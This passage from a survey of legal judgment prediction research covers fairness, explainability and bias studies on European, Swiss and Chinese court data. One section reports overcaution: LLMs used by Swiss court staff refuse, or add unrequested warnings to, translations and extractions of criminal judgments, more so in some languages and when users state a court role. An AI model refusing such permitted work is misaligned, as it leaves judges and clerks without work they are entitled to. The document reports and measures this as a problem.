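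The researchers then used adversarial training, in which parts of a network work against each other. The main network turns a text x into features F(x), and a classifier C uses them to predict the outcome y. Additional networks Dₖ use the same features to guess things that should not matter: which state the applicant sued, how long the text is, and which of the rejected words it contains. Each Dₖ learns to guess as well as it can, while the main network and the classifier learn to minimize

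L(C(F(x)), y) − Σ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ).

Here L measures error, yₖ is the correct answer for guess k, and λₖ sets how much that guess counts. Because of the minus sign, training favors features that help predict the outcome but make the guesses fail. If this works perfectly, nobody can tell from the features whether the text contained "represented".

The table shows the percentage of the models' top paragraphs that matched an expert's, using the same kind of comparison as in 2021.

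| What the model predicts | Random selection | Ordinary model | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation | 28 | 30 | 34 |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 37 | 39 | 45 |
| Which articles the state violated | 37 | 40 | 46 |
| The same, when told which articles the applicant invoked | 37 | 41 | 45 |

The ordinary model in the first row had a macro-F1 of 0.81, yet its top paragraphs matched the expert's only slightly more often than random paragraphs did. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a model relies on legally relevant facts.

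Adversarial training improved the match on all four tasks and hardly changed prediction accuracy. Each comparison uses only 25 or 50 marked cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In the first row, the expert who chose the words to remove had also marked the paragraphs, which could have favored the method. The other rows show similar gains using the 2021 markings by a different lawyer.

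The method is seriously limited as a way of removing bias because it works only on cues that someone has identified. When the task was to predict which articles the applicant had invoked, removing words barely reduced the decision trees' accuracy, because the trees used other words instead. The researchers suspect that their final models also shifted to cues that the team had not found. Similarly, a model trained without an applicant's nationality could use a proxy such as the name of a town.

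### How much experts disagree

All these scores use one lawyer's markings as the right answer. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in human rights law to mark the same 40 cases. For each article the applicant had invoked, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The 40 cases yielded 76 pairs of case and article.

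The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of words on which the experts agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each expert marked 20 percent of the words at random, they would agree on about 68 percent of all words, because most words would be unmarked by both. Kappa would then be about 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. The two experts averaged 0.24. Their highest score on any pair was 0.56, and on three pairs they agreed less than chance would predict.

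Some of the disagreement came from how Xu and colleagues had set the task. Agreement was lower on Article 6, which covers several fair-trial rights, and the experts did not know which of them the applicant had invoked. It was also lower when the facts were long. Clearer instructions could help with Article 6. But the Convention's wording is deliberately abstract, so competent lawyers can also interpret it differently and disagree about which facts matter.

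The models agreed with the experts much less, with an average kappa of 0.09 to 0.12. Models that also received the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, raising macro-F1 from about 0.76 to 0.81, but their agreement with the experts hardly changed.

These results make any plausibility score hard to interpret. A model that copied one expert's markings exactly would score 1 against that expert but only 0.24 on average against the other. A kappa of 0.12 is far below a perfect score, but it is half of what a second expert achieved. A low score could mean that the model relies on irrelevant facts or on facts another lawyer would have chosen. In either case, an auditor could not tell from the score whether the model treats groups differently.

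### Do fairer models have better explanations?

*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) tested whether making a model fairer also makes it more explainable, and vice versa. The study used 4,500 Strasbourg cases, each labeled with one of five common articles, and grouped the applicants by whether they had sued an Eastern European state. About 80 percent of the applicants in the training data had sued one. A model counted as fair if its macro-F1 was equal for the two groups. Like equalized odds, this measure can't detect bias in the court's own decisions.

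Brandl and colleagues tried four methods of making the model fairer on these cases. One repeats cases from the smaller group until the groups are the same size for each article, and another also gives more weight to the group with larger errors. The other two penalize overconfident predictions, on the theory that a model becomes overconfident when it relies on a few simple cues. A fifth method replaces words that reveal a person's group with neutral ones, but they saw no straightforward way to remove every sign of which state was involved. They also trained three models that select their own rationales, much like the 2021 model.

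| Strasbourg models | Gap in macro-F1 between groups (points) | Explanation's match with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.2 | 49% |
| Four methods meant to improve fairness | 0.5 to 3.0 | 49% to 51% |
| Three methods meant to improve explanations | 0.6 to 2.5 | 51% to 57% |

Every method widened the gap between the two groups' scores, including the methods designed to narrow it. Some of the widening was harmless, since one of the penalties on overconfidence raised both groups' scores, but one group's more than the other's. The methods for improving explanations brought them closer to human rationales but did not make the model fairer. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent.

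The Strasbourg results only weakly support that conclusion, because the gap was just 0.2 points and could hardly be reduced. The researchers' other dataset, in which models predict people's medical occupations from short biographies, was a better test because the ordinary model's macro-F1 differed by 2 points between men and women. Only one of five methods clearly reduced that gap, to 1 point, and its explanations matched human rationales slightly less well than the ordinary model's did.

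Another experiment with the biographies shows that explanations can sometimes reveal bias clearly. The researchers trained models on data in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary model then failed to recognize any of the male nurses in the test data. Its explanations showed that "she" and "her" counted toward "nurse" and "he" counted against it. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones raised the F1 score for male nurses from 0 to 0.62.

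An auditor who read those explanations would have found the problem immediately, but the bias was extreme and depended on a few common words obviously connected with gender. Bias would be less obvious in the explanations of a model that inferred an applicant's background from the name of a prison or the type of complaint.

### A penalty that changed explanations but not fairness

El Kacemi and colleagues asked whether trying to reduce a model's bias affects how faithful its explanations are. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text, on the 11,000 *LexGLUE* cases to predict which articles the state had violated. They then added a penalty based on a psychological theory that people stereotype groups by perceived warmth and competence.

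The penalty uses 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable". For each pair that appears in a batch of training cases, it equals

max(0, cos(h⁺, h⁻) + 0.5),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal representations of the two words. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so training pushes the opposites apart. The penalty does not directly weaken a link between a group and a trait, such as "Roma" and "deceptive", and the researchers acknowledge that it could therefore change the representations without making predictions fairer.

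The researchers explained the predictions with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of the text. Suppose a model gives a 0.2 probability of a violation with both "beaten" and "police" hidden, 0.5 with only "beaten" visible, 0.4 with only "police" visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Adding "beaten" raises the probability by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes after "police", so its SHAP value is the average, 0.4. The value for "police" is 0.3. Together the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A long text has too many combinations of words to try them all, so the researchers tested a sample.

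El Kacemi and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds, numbers that determine the random choices made in training. Using several seeds mattered because the penalty seemed to improve accuracy with one seed but slightly reduced it with the other four. The table gives averages over the five seeds. The fairness and sufficiency figures cover the seven articles with enough test cases.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
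|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Demographic parity gap, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Demographic parity gap, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Equalized odds gap, ethnicity | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| Equalized odds gap, gender | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Change in prediction when only the top 5% of words remain | 0.128 | 0.170 |

The penalty did not consistently change fairness. The last row measures sufficiency, where a lower figure means a more faithful explanation. Sufficiency got worse with every seed, whether the researchers kept 1, 5 or 10 percent of the words. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Sufficiency also got worse on average with a different explanation method that doesn't need to sample word combinations.

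The researchers then repeated the experiment with shuffled pairs, so that "honest" might be paired with "unskilled". Sufficiency worsened by about the same amount, from 0.123 to 0.162, and fairness again stayed the same. The effect on explanations therefore came from forcing paired words apart, not from stereotypes. Using pairs such as "man" and "woman" did not reduce the gender gap either.

An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have seen a clear change and might have assumed that the model's treatment of different groups had changed too. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly. None of their methods improved fairness, so their experiment can't show whether explanations would stay the same if fairness did improve.

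The fairness figures are doubtful because the researchers inferred each case's group from keywords. The gender list contains both "she" and "he", so it separates the 931 cases that mention any gendered word from the 69 that mention none, rather than comparing women with men. The ethnicity list picks out 136 cases with words such as "Roma", "refugee" or "minority". It would include a dispute between minority shareholders and miss a Roma applicant whose ethnicity the court did not mention. A second grouping, based on software that recognizes names of groups, found 59 cases and led to the same conclusion, but it also depends on what the court wrote. Even with accurate groups, a demographic parity gap could reflect differences in the kinds of complaint rather than bias.

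The model also processed only part of most cases. About 80 percent of the training documents exceed BERT's limit of 512 word pieces, so the researchers kept the first 256 and the last 256 and discarded the middle. If a medical report appeared there, neither the prediction nor the explanation could reflect it.

The sufficiency scores may also mean little, because hiding 95 percent of the words produces a text unlike anything the model saw in training. Without the penalty, sufficiency was almost the same whether the researchers kept 1 percent of the words or 10 percent. This suggests that the score partly measures how the model reacts to having almost no text.

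### Systems that reason with legal factors

Some older programs reason in steps that a lawyer can follow, so no one has to guess which words mattered. They describe a case by its factors, which are typical facts that favor one side. HYPO, from 1987, compared trade secret cases this way, and CATO and IBP developed the approach further. In their Swiss paper, Santosh and colleagues describe how such predictors relate factors to legal issues and compare the case with earlier ones.

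Suppose a company accuses a former employee of stealing a secret recipe. The employee signed a confidentiality agreement, which favors the company, but the company had revealed part of the recipe at a trade fair, which favors him. If employees won most earlier cases with both factors, the program can cite those cases and predict that he will win. This explanation resembles a legal argument, and it is also faithful because it gives the steps the program used to make the prediction.

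However, someone has to decide which factors are present. A later system, SMILE, was built to identify them automatically from a description of the case and pass them to IBP. This saves work, but SMILE could also be biased in how it interprets the text.

Joe Collenette, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon applied the factor approach to Strasbourg cases on the right to a fair trial. Their program uses a tree of the factors the court considers. The user answers the questions at the ends of the branches, and the program combines the answers into a conclusion. Medvedeva and McBride object that only a judge can settle these questions with authority, so the user must supply part of the decision that the program is supposed to predict. For example, the parties' dispute may be about whether a trial took unreasonably long.

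This also limits what the program's explanations can reveal about bias. An auditor can check every rule and see how each answer affected the result, which is impossible with LegalBERT. If a user thinks two years is too long for a local businessman to wait for trial but acceptable for a migrant, however, the explanation records only the two answers. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to compare users' answers in similar cases.

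## Language, region and lower courts in Swiss appeals

Researchers who tested Strasbourg models for fairness often had to guess an applicant's group from words in the judgment. They can avoid some of this guesswork with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, because its records include each judgment's language, its area of law, and the canton (one of Switzerland's 26 regions) the case came from. But the published data do not list the parties' sex, religion or nationality, and the court removes their names.

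The Swiss Federal Supreme Court is the last level of appeal in Switzerland and often focuses on a few disputed points in a lower court's decision. For *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) collected about 85,000 of its cases from 2000 to 2020, each written in one of three languages. They split the cases by date and used those from 2015 and 2016 to tune their models.

| | German | French | Italian |
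|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 49,882 | 31,094 | 4,292 |
| Training cases, 2000 to 2014 | 35,452 | 21,179 | 3,072 |
| Successful appeals among them | 8,369 (24%) | 5,197 (25%) | 625 (20%) |
| Test cases, 2017 to 2020 | 9,725 | 6,820 | 812 |
| Successful appeals among them | 1,915 (20%) | 1,264 (19%) | 152 (19%) |

The labels simplify the court's decisions. Niklaus and colleagues counted partial success as success and left out cases in which the court granted one part of the main request and refused another. They also left out appeals that the court rejected on formal grounds, because the facts section does not describe those grounds. This avoids the problem in the Strasbourg data, where models learned to recognize inadmissible cases by their stock opening sentence, but it leaves the models unable to predict whether the court will consider an appeal at all.

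The models read only the facts section. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that the court often words this section to support its reasoning. The task is therefore classification in Medvedeva and colleagues' terms, even though the test cases are newer than the training cases.

### Why the Italian results were worse

A program that always predicts "dismissed" is right in about 80 percent of the test cases but has a macro-F1 of 0.45. The hierarchical BERT model of 2021 had a macro-F1 of 0.69 in German and 0.70 in French, but 0.57 in Italian.

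Italian cases are scarce, and few of them are successful appeals. If the 625 successful Italian appeals in the training data were spread evenly over four areas of law and 15 years, there would be about ten for each area and year. Mistakes on successful appeals also lower macro-F1 more than they lower accuracy. A model that correctly predicts 91 of the 152 successful appeals in the Italian test set, but wrongly predicts success in 99 of the 660 dismissals, has a macro-F1 of 0.70. If it missed 30 more successful appeals, its accuracy would fall only from 80 to 77 percent, but its macro-F1 would fall to 0.62.

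The shortage of Italian cases explained only part of the gap in the 2021 results. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) raised the Italian score from 0.57 to 0.68 without adding any cases. They attributed much of the improvement to a small correction in how the program fills the empty space after short documents.

Adding machine translations of the German and French cases to the training set raised the Italian score to 0.72, slightly above the scores for the other two languages. A multilingual model trained only on German and French cases scored 0.68 on Italian, compared with 0.66 for the same model trained only on Italian cases. Adding translated appeals from India's Supreme Court helped a little more, although a model trained on Indian cases alone did no better than random guessing.

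Differences between areas of law proved harder to remove. The multilingual model trained on all the translations scored 0.84 in criminal law but 0.58 in public law, which covers disputes with the state, even though public law had the most training cases. The 2021 paper suggests that criminal cases are easier to predict because Swiss criminal case law is more uniform, defendants get the benefit of the doubt, and clerks write more useful facts. Clerks told the researchers that the facts take about 45 percent of the drafting time in criminal cases, compared with about 10 percent in general. If this explanation is right, the model's accuracy depends partly on how carefully the court describes a case.

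### Comparing groups in four courts

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, combined the Swiss data with cases from Strasbourg, the US Supreme Court and China. They call a model fair if its macro-F1 is similar for every group. The groups came from different kinds of records:

- For Strasbourg, a program searched the facts for the applicant's year of birth and for words such as "she" or "husband". The court's database supplied the state that the applicant had sued.
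- For the US Supreme Court, an existing research database listed the respondent and classified each decision as liberal or conservative. The researchers sorted the respondents into broader types.
- The Swiss and Chinese groups came from attributes already recorded in those datasets.

The prediction tasks also differ. The American model identifies the subject of a case, not its outcome, and the Chinese model predicts which of six ranges a prison sentence falls into.

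| Court | Attribute | Macro-F1 by group |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | State sued | Central and Eastern Europe 0.70, others 0.49 |
| | Applicant's sex | Women 0.61, men 0.54 |
| | Applicant's age | 35 or younger 0.46, middle group 0.60, over 65 0.57 |
| US Supreme Court | Respondent | Organization 0.81, facility 0.81, public body 0.77, person 0.75 |
| | Direction of decision | Conservative 0.81, liberal 0.76 |
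| Switzerland | Language | French 0.71, German 0.68, Italian 0.65 |
| | Area of law | Criminal 0.83, social 0.71, civil 0.66, public 0.57 |
| | Region | From 0.74 (eastern Switzerland) to 0.64 (federal cases) |
| China | Defendant's sex | Men 0.60, women 0.60 |
| | Region | From 0.67 (Beijing) to 0.56 (Sichuan) |

The size of the gap between the states sued in Strasbourg is uncertain. Another set of results in the same paper implies a gap of about 17 points rather than 21. Brandl and colleagues later found almost no gap for a similar grouping when they used only five common articles, so rare articles may explain much of the difference.

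The smallest group had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes. Women were a minority of the Strasbourg applicants whose sex the program could identify, but the model did better on their cases. In China, women were 8 percent of the defendants in the training data, but their score was almost the same as men's.

The gap between regions may partly reflect the gap between areas of law. Public law, the hardest area to predict, makes up 42 percent of the Swiss cases from federal bodies but only 27 percent of those from eastern Switzerland. That can't explain the whole regional gap, because the model also scored 0.73 on federal criminal cases and 0.87 on criminal cases from eastern Switzerland. The language gap also varies by area of law. The scores for French and Italian cases were almost equal in public law, at 0.57 and 0.56, but were 0.82 and 0.69 in criminal law.

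Equal macro-F1 scores still can't rule out bias in the court's own decisions. In the training years of the Swiss data, appellants won 20 percent of Italian-language cases but 24 or 25 percent of cases in the other languages. The gap had almost disappeared by the test years. It may simply reflect different kinds of cases, but macro-F1 doesn't measure the gap and can't be used to explain it.

### Training for equal accuracy

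Ordinary training minimizes average error over all cases. Italian cases are 5 percent of the Swiss training set, so even a large improvement on them barely changes the average. Chalkidis and colleagues tried drawing equal numbers of cases from each group at every training step, then combined this balanced sampling with four methods.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) concentrates on the groups with the largest errors. Each group g has a weight, which the program updates from its previous value ŵ and the group's current loss L, a measure of error:

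w(g) = ŵ(g) × exp(L(g)) / W,

where W makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose German, French and Italian start with a third each, and their losses are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. After one step, Italian's weight is 0.43. If the losses stay the same, it is 0.53 after the next, so more than half of the training signal now comes from Italian cases.

V-REx (risk extrapolation) minimizes the average loss plus a penalty of λ times the variance of the groups' losses. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty if rescaling the model's scores for one group alone would reduce that group's error, which favors patterns that hold equally well in every group. Adversarial removal hides the group from the model the same way researchers hid irrelevant cues in Strasbourg cases.

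The table shows the average macro-F1 across the Swiss groups, followed by the score of the worst-performing group.

| Method | Language | Area of law | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Balanced sampling only | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| Group DRO | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| V-REx | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
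| IRM | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.62 |

Group DRO almost eliminated the gap between languages and raised the average score. It also narrowed the gap between areas of law, but by making the model worse overall. The average fell by 12 points, and even the worst-performing area lost four. This would look like progress to someone who measured only the difference between groups.

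No method beat ordinary training for the worst-performing area of law or region. Results for the other courts were also mixed. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that these methods had worked in controlled experiments, but real court data have uneven groups and outcomes, and their proportions change over time.

The Swiss figures suggest more specific reasons. Balancing the languages requires training the model on each Italian case about 12 times as often as each German one, so it may memorize the Italian cases. Giving public law cases more weight cannot supply information that the facts section lacks. Adversarial removal can also discard information the model needs, such as whether a case is a tax dispute or a burglary appeal.

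### Marking the reasons in 108 cases

In the 2024 study of Swiss cases, Santosh and colleagues tested whether the models that predicted best also relied on the right facts. Over five months, two law students and a lawyer labeled passages of the facts in 108 cases as supporting or opposing the court's decision. There were 36 cases in each language, and half of the 108 were successful appeals. Earlier studies had collected only supporting passages. The experts could label parts of a sentence differently. For example, if a court upheld a worker's dismissal, "the company had warned her twice" would support the decision, while "but only after she complained" might oppose it.

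The experts could read the court's full reasoning, unlike those in the Strasbourg study by Xu and colleagues, who had to predict the outcome themselves. All three marked the German cases. For each pair of experts, the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked was between 0.64 and 0.82. These figures are not directly comparable with the Strasbourg experts' kappa of 0.24, because kappa subtracts chance agreement and this measure does not. The Swiss figures also include the lower court's name, which is easy to spot. Agreement was weaker on opposing passages. The experts then resolved their disagreements through discussion, so the final dataset has one answer even where competent lawyers might disagree.

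For the occlusion test, the researchers used 74 of the cases and removed one to four passages with the same label at a time, creating about 28,000 shortened texts. They subtracted the model's confidence in the shortened text from its confidence in the full one. A positive result meant that the model had treated the removed passages as support, a negative one as opposition, and zero as neutral. The table compares three of the six kinds of model. The first number is macro-F1 for predicting outcomes and the second is F1 for identifying supporting passages.

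| Training | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language | 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.11 |
| One model for all languages | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.19 |
| One model, plus translated cases | 0.71 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.20 |

Adding translations improved predictions in all three languages. It also made the model better at identifying supporting passages in Italian, but worse in German and French. Of the six models, the separate French model predicted French outcomes best but had the lowest score for identifying supporting passages.

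F1 for opposing passages was below 0.04 for every model, partly because of the test's design. The German test had 201 texts with opposing passages removed and 11,325 with neutral ones removed, and it counted even tiny changes in confidence. If removing neutral passages raised confidence slightly in half of those texts, a model that recognized every opposing passage would score only about 0.07. The high French scores are misleading for a similar reason, since supporting passages account for 39 percent of the French texts, compared with 10 percent of the German and 2 percent of the Italian ones. Comparisons between models in the same language are more trustworthy. Santosh and colleagues say that a better measure would take the size of each change into account.

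### Swapping the lower court's name

The facts section usually names the court whose decision is under appeal. Santosh and colleagues replaced this name with those of other lower courts and left the rest of the text unchanged, a test they call Lower Court Insertion. The name averages about 7 words in a text of 350. They made roughly 1,100 altered texts and measured how each swap changed the predicted chance of success.

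| Model and language | Average fall, when the chance fell (points) | Average rise, when it rose (points) | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, German | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| Separate model, French | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.9% |
| Separate model, Italian | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| One model plus translations, German | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4.8% |
| One model plus translations, French | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.4% |
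| One model plus translations, Italian | 6.1 | 3.2 | 8.9% |

Most changes were small, but some reversed the prediction. The joint training that had raised Italian accuracy also made the Italian predictions far more sensitive to the court's name, and about one in 11 flipped when the name was changed. The percentages are uncertain because all the altered texts come from at most 108 cases. A developer who checked only macro-F1 would have seen the Italian results improve and missed the greater sensitivity.

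Santosh and colleagues think the lower court's name should have no effect in an unbiased model. This seems right for a tool that advises judges. An appellant with a good argument should not lose because the court that ruled against her has a strong reputation.

The lower court's name may be legitimate information for a lawyer who wants a forecast. If the Supreme Court overturns 30 percent of one court's decisions and 10 percent of another's because the first makes more mistakes, the forecast should account for that. Medvedeva and colleagues defended using place names in Strasbourg cases on similar grounds. But the overturn rate could also reflect Supreme Court judges' unfair distrust of a particular canton, and a model would learn that distrust along with the real difference in quality.

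The lower court's name can also indicate the type of case. Naming a social insurance court in a drunk-driving appeal would make the text unrealistic, and the contradiction might cause part of the change in the prediction. A stricter test would swap only the names of courts of the same kind and compare the change in the prediction with how often the Supreme Court overturns each court in similar cases. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023), a later benchmark with data from all 26 cantons as well as the Supreme Court, could supply some of the lower-court decisions for this test.

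### Searching for words that describe people

The Swiss data do not list the parties' personal characteristics, so Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2025), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, searched the facts of the cases for words describing such characteristics. They started with 70 terms from Holistic Bias, a list compiled at Facebook of 769 English descriptions of people. Experts had marked these 70 as terms to avoid. The researchers translated them into German, French and Italian and added related forms.

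They then used a binomial test to check whether each word appeared unusually often in dismissed or successful appeals. About 76.2 percent of the training cases were dismissals, so if the French word "victime" (victim) had no connection with the outcome, about 2,993 of its 3,928 appearances would be expected in dismissed cases. The actual number was 3,132, or 79.7 percent. A difference that large would be extremely unlikely by chance.

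In all, 20 words leaned toward dismissal and 27 toward success, but the list gives little evidence of prejudice. The German word for "housewife" leaned toward success but the Italian one toward dismissal, and "Arab" leaned toward dismissal in French but success in German. Some translations had also lost the original meaning. For example, "entitled", an insult in English when it means spoiled, became "intitulé" in French, which describes a document's heading.

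The statistics are also weak. Wehnert and colleagues accepted any result with less than a 10 percent probability of arising by chance, which produces many false positives when a study tests many words. They also counted each appearance of a word separately, so one long judgment could count many times.

The researchers then trained models on the facts of the cases and measured how much each word contributed to the predictions. Only "victime" and its German equivalent, "Opfer", consistently pushed predictions toward dismissal. In one employment case, a cantonal court had found that an employee was not a victim of bullying but ordered the company to pay him 26,000 francs. The company appealed and at least partly won. The model had predicted dismissal, and "victime" contributed to that prediction, although the word referred to the company's opponent and appeared in a sentence saying he was not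 a victim.

Wehnert and colleagues conclude that they found quirks of legal language, not social bias. This does not rule out social bias in the court or the models, because word counts do not identify who brought an appeal. They plan to identify the parties and check who won.

### Language models inside the court

LLMs have not replaced the trained Swiss predictors. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), a paper on Czech family law, notes that LLMs without task-specific training did worse than trained models on both Swiss and Strasbourg cases. The Swiss court's judges and clerks do use LLMs, run on the court's own computers, to draft translations and summaries, according to *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers works at the court.

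Criminal judgments describe violence and sexual abuse, which can trigger a model's safety training and lead it to refuse the task or add a warning. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested models similar to the court's on 100 sensitive passages and found that refusals and warnings depended heavily on the output language. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6 percent of translations into French, 4.6 percent into Italian and 1.9 percent into German. Gemma 4 rarely refused but added warnings to 20 percent of its Italian translations and 41 percent of its English ones.

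Telling a model that the user works for a court can make it refuse more often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, asked four small models to extract key information from the facts of 200 Swiss criminal judgments. They then repeated the requests with an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. Refusals by Apertus, a Swiss model, rose from 1.1 to 19.3 percent in French but only from 0.8 to 2.5 percent in German. Two of the other models hardly ever refused, with or without the statement. Court clerks who followed the usual advice to state their role would therefore meet far more refusals from Apertus on these passages in French than in German.

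## Charge and sentence prediction in China

Chinese criminal courts convict almost everyone who stands trial. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the acquittal rate in public prosecutions has stayed below 0.1 percent since 2010. A model trained on these courts' judgments can learn to predict the charge and the length of the sentence, but it has very few acquittals to learn from. By comparison, about one in five Swiss appeals succeeds, which gives a model thousands of successful appeals to learn from.

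The best-known Chinese dataset is CAIL2018. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (*CAIL2018*, 2018) built it from 5.7 million criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the public database of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. They kept judgments with a single defendant and dropped charges with fewer than 30 cases, which left 2,676,075 cases. The input is the facts section of the judgment, and the labels are the criminal law articles the court applied, the charge and the prison term. For example, one case is labelled "article 234", "intentional injury" and "12 months".

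The researchers also dropped the first 102 articles of the criminal law because they don't relate to specific charges. Those articles contain the general rules on self-defense, mental illness and the age of criminal responsibility. Training on these labels therefore never requires a model to determine whether one of those rules applies.

### Predicting the articles, charge and sentence in order

A judge first finds the relevant articles, then settles the charge, and then sets the sentence. TOPJUDGE, a model from 2018, follows the same order, as *Legal Judgment Prediction via Multi-Perspective Bi-Feedback Network* (2019) explains. If x is the facts, a the articles, c the charge and t the prison term, the model breaks the judgment down as

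P(a, c, t | x) = P(a | x) × P(c | x, a) × P(t | x, a, c).

Earlier predictions help with later ones. For example, a charge of theft makes some sentences much more likely than others. But predicting the wrong law article can lead to the wrong charge and sentence, so the 2019 model also uses later predictions to check earlier ones.

Models predict common charges very accurately. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019) reports that in a 2018 competition on this data, F1 scores for law articles and charges exceeded 95 percent when pooled over all cases, but prison terms remained much harder to predict. The competition's final round used 35,922 documents that appeared after the teams had submitted their models, according to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018). The task was still classification rather than forecasting, because the facts came from finished judgments.

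A model can be accurate overall but still do poorly on rare charges. The ten most common charges cover 79 percent of the cases and average about 211,000 cases each, while the ten rarest average about 320. One of Xiao and colleagues' models named the right charge in 97.6 percent of cases, but when the share of cases it found was calculated for each charge and then averaged over all charges, the result, called macro-recall, was only 21 percent. A simpler model with 94 percent accuracy had a macro-recall of 56 percent.

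Similar charges are hard for models to tell apart because a single fact can separate them. Snatching a bag is forcible seizure, but doing so while armed is robbery. An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, added a weapon to 200 cases of forcible seizure and checked whether five models changed the charge. BERT kept the old charge in 14.5 percent of cases when the weapon was a knife and in 88 percent when it was a baton. It had apparently learned to associate knives with robbery without learning the rule about weapons.

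The models did even worse when the researchers changed the location of fatal traffic accidents to a road closed to the public, which changes the charge to negligent homicide. The models still predicted the original charge in 80 to 98 percent of cases. One response is to teach a model directly how similar articles of law differ. LADAN, which *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024) summarizes, compares similar articles and then searches the facts of a case for whatever distinguishes them.

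### Models that learn to convict

Chinese prosecutors drop many weak cases before trial, so the judgments that models learn from don't include them. An and colleagues tested how this affects a model's predictions. Most Chinese judges require four elements for a crime: a person who can bear responsibility, harm to something the law protects, harmful conduct, and intent or negligence. The researchers removed one element at a time from 685 cases by deleting every sentence about it. A model consistent with the presumption of innocence should then stop predicting guilt.

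When the researchers deleted all sentences about the defendant's conduct, the five models still predicted the same charge in 57 to 71 percent of cases. The figure was 77 to 92 percent when they deleted sentences about the defendant, but this is less damning, since a human reader might also assume that a defendant is a sane adult if the text doesn't describe them. The models made these predictions even though they had trained on some of the 462 real cases of innocence that the researchers had found among prosecutors' decisions and added to CAIL2018.

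In *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had an LLM rewrite convictions to create more cases with innocent defendants. In one illegal logging case, the LLM reduced the amount of timber from more than 10 cubic meters, the legal threshold, to 3. DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal LLM, correctly judged 61 percent of the guilty defendants in one test set and none of the innocent ones. The researchers then trained general-purpose models to determine which crime the conduct amounts to, whether something such as self-defense justified it, and whether the defendant was too young or too ill to bear responsibility. One model's accuracy on the rewritten and original cases combined rose from 30 to 87 percent.

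Some of the rewritten cases get the law wrong. For example, the third question treats blindness as a ground for innocence, but under China's criminal law, courts can only reduce or waive a blind offender's punishment. Others are implausible, such as an "innocent" case in which a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building. A model can learn to recognize such odd stories without learning when a defendant is innocent.

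### A lawyer inside the model

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, try to counter the bias without further training. They argue that the facts in a criminal judgment largely follow the prosecution's story, so a model that accepts them as neutral has already half accepted its case. In their system, one LLM plays both judge and defense lawyer, and works through Zhang and colleagues' three questions in order:

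1. For the first question only, the model extracts who acted, against whom, what they did and with what state of mind.
2. As judge, it gives a provisional answer.
3. As lawyer, it attacks that answer with evidence from the facts.
4. As judge again, it gives a final answer, accepting only arguments that fit the facts.
5. If the answer favors the defendant, it acquits and skips the remaining questions.

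The study's main result, a fall in wrongful guilty predictions from 82.93 to 16.69 percent, comes from South Korean rather than Chinese cases. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals that they found by searching for phrases such as "self-defense" and "lack of proof". The 82.93 percent rate is for a model trained on the rewritten Chinese cases, which taught it little that helped with real acquittals. For Chinese cases, the study relied on the rewritten ones, including 560 from CAIL2018, half of which had innocent defendants.

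The table compares OBJECTION with a simpler method that uses the same model and the same three questions but no lawyer.

| Cases and model | Innocent defendants predicted guilty | Guilty defendants predicted innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.2% → 10.7% | 3.9% → 33.9% |
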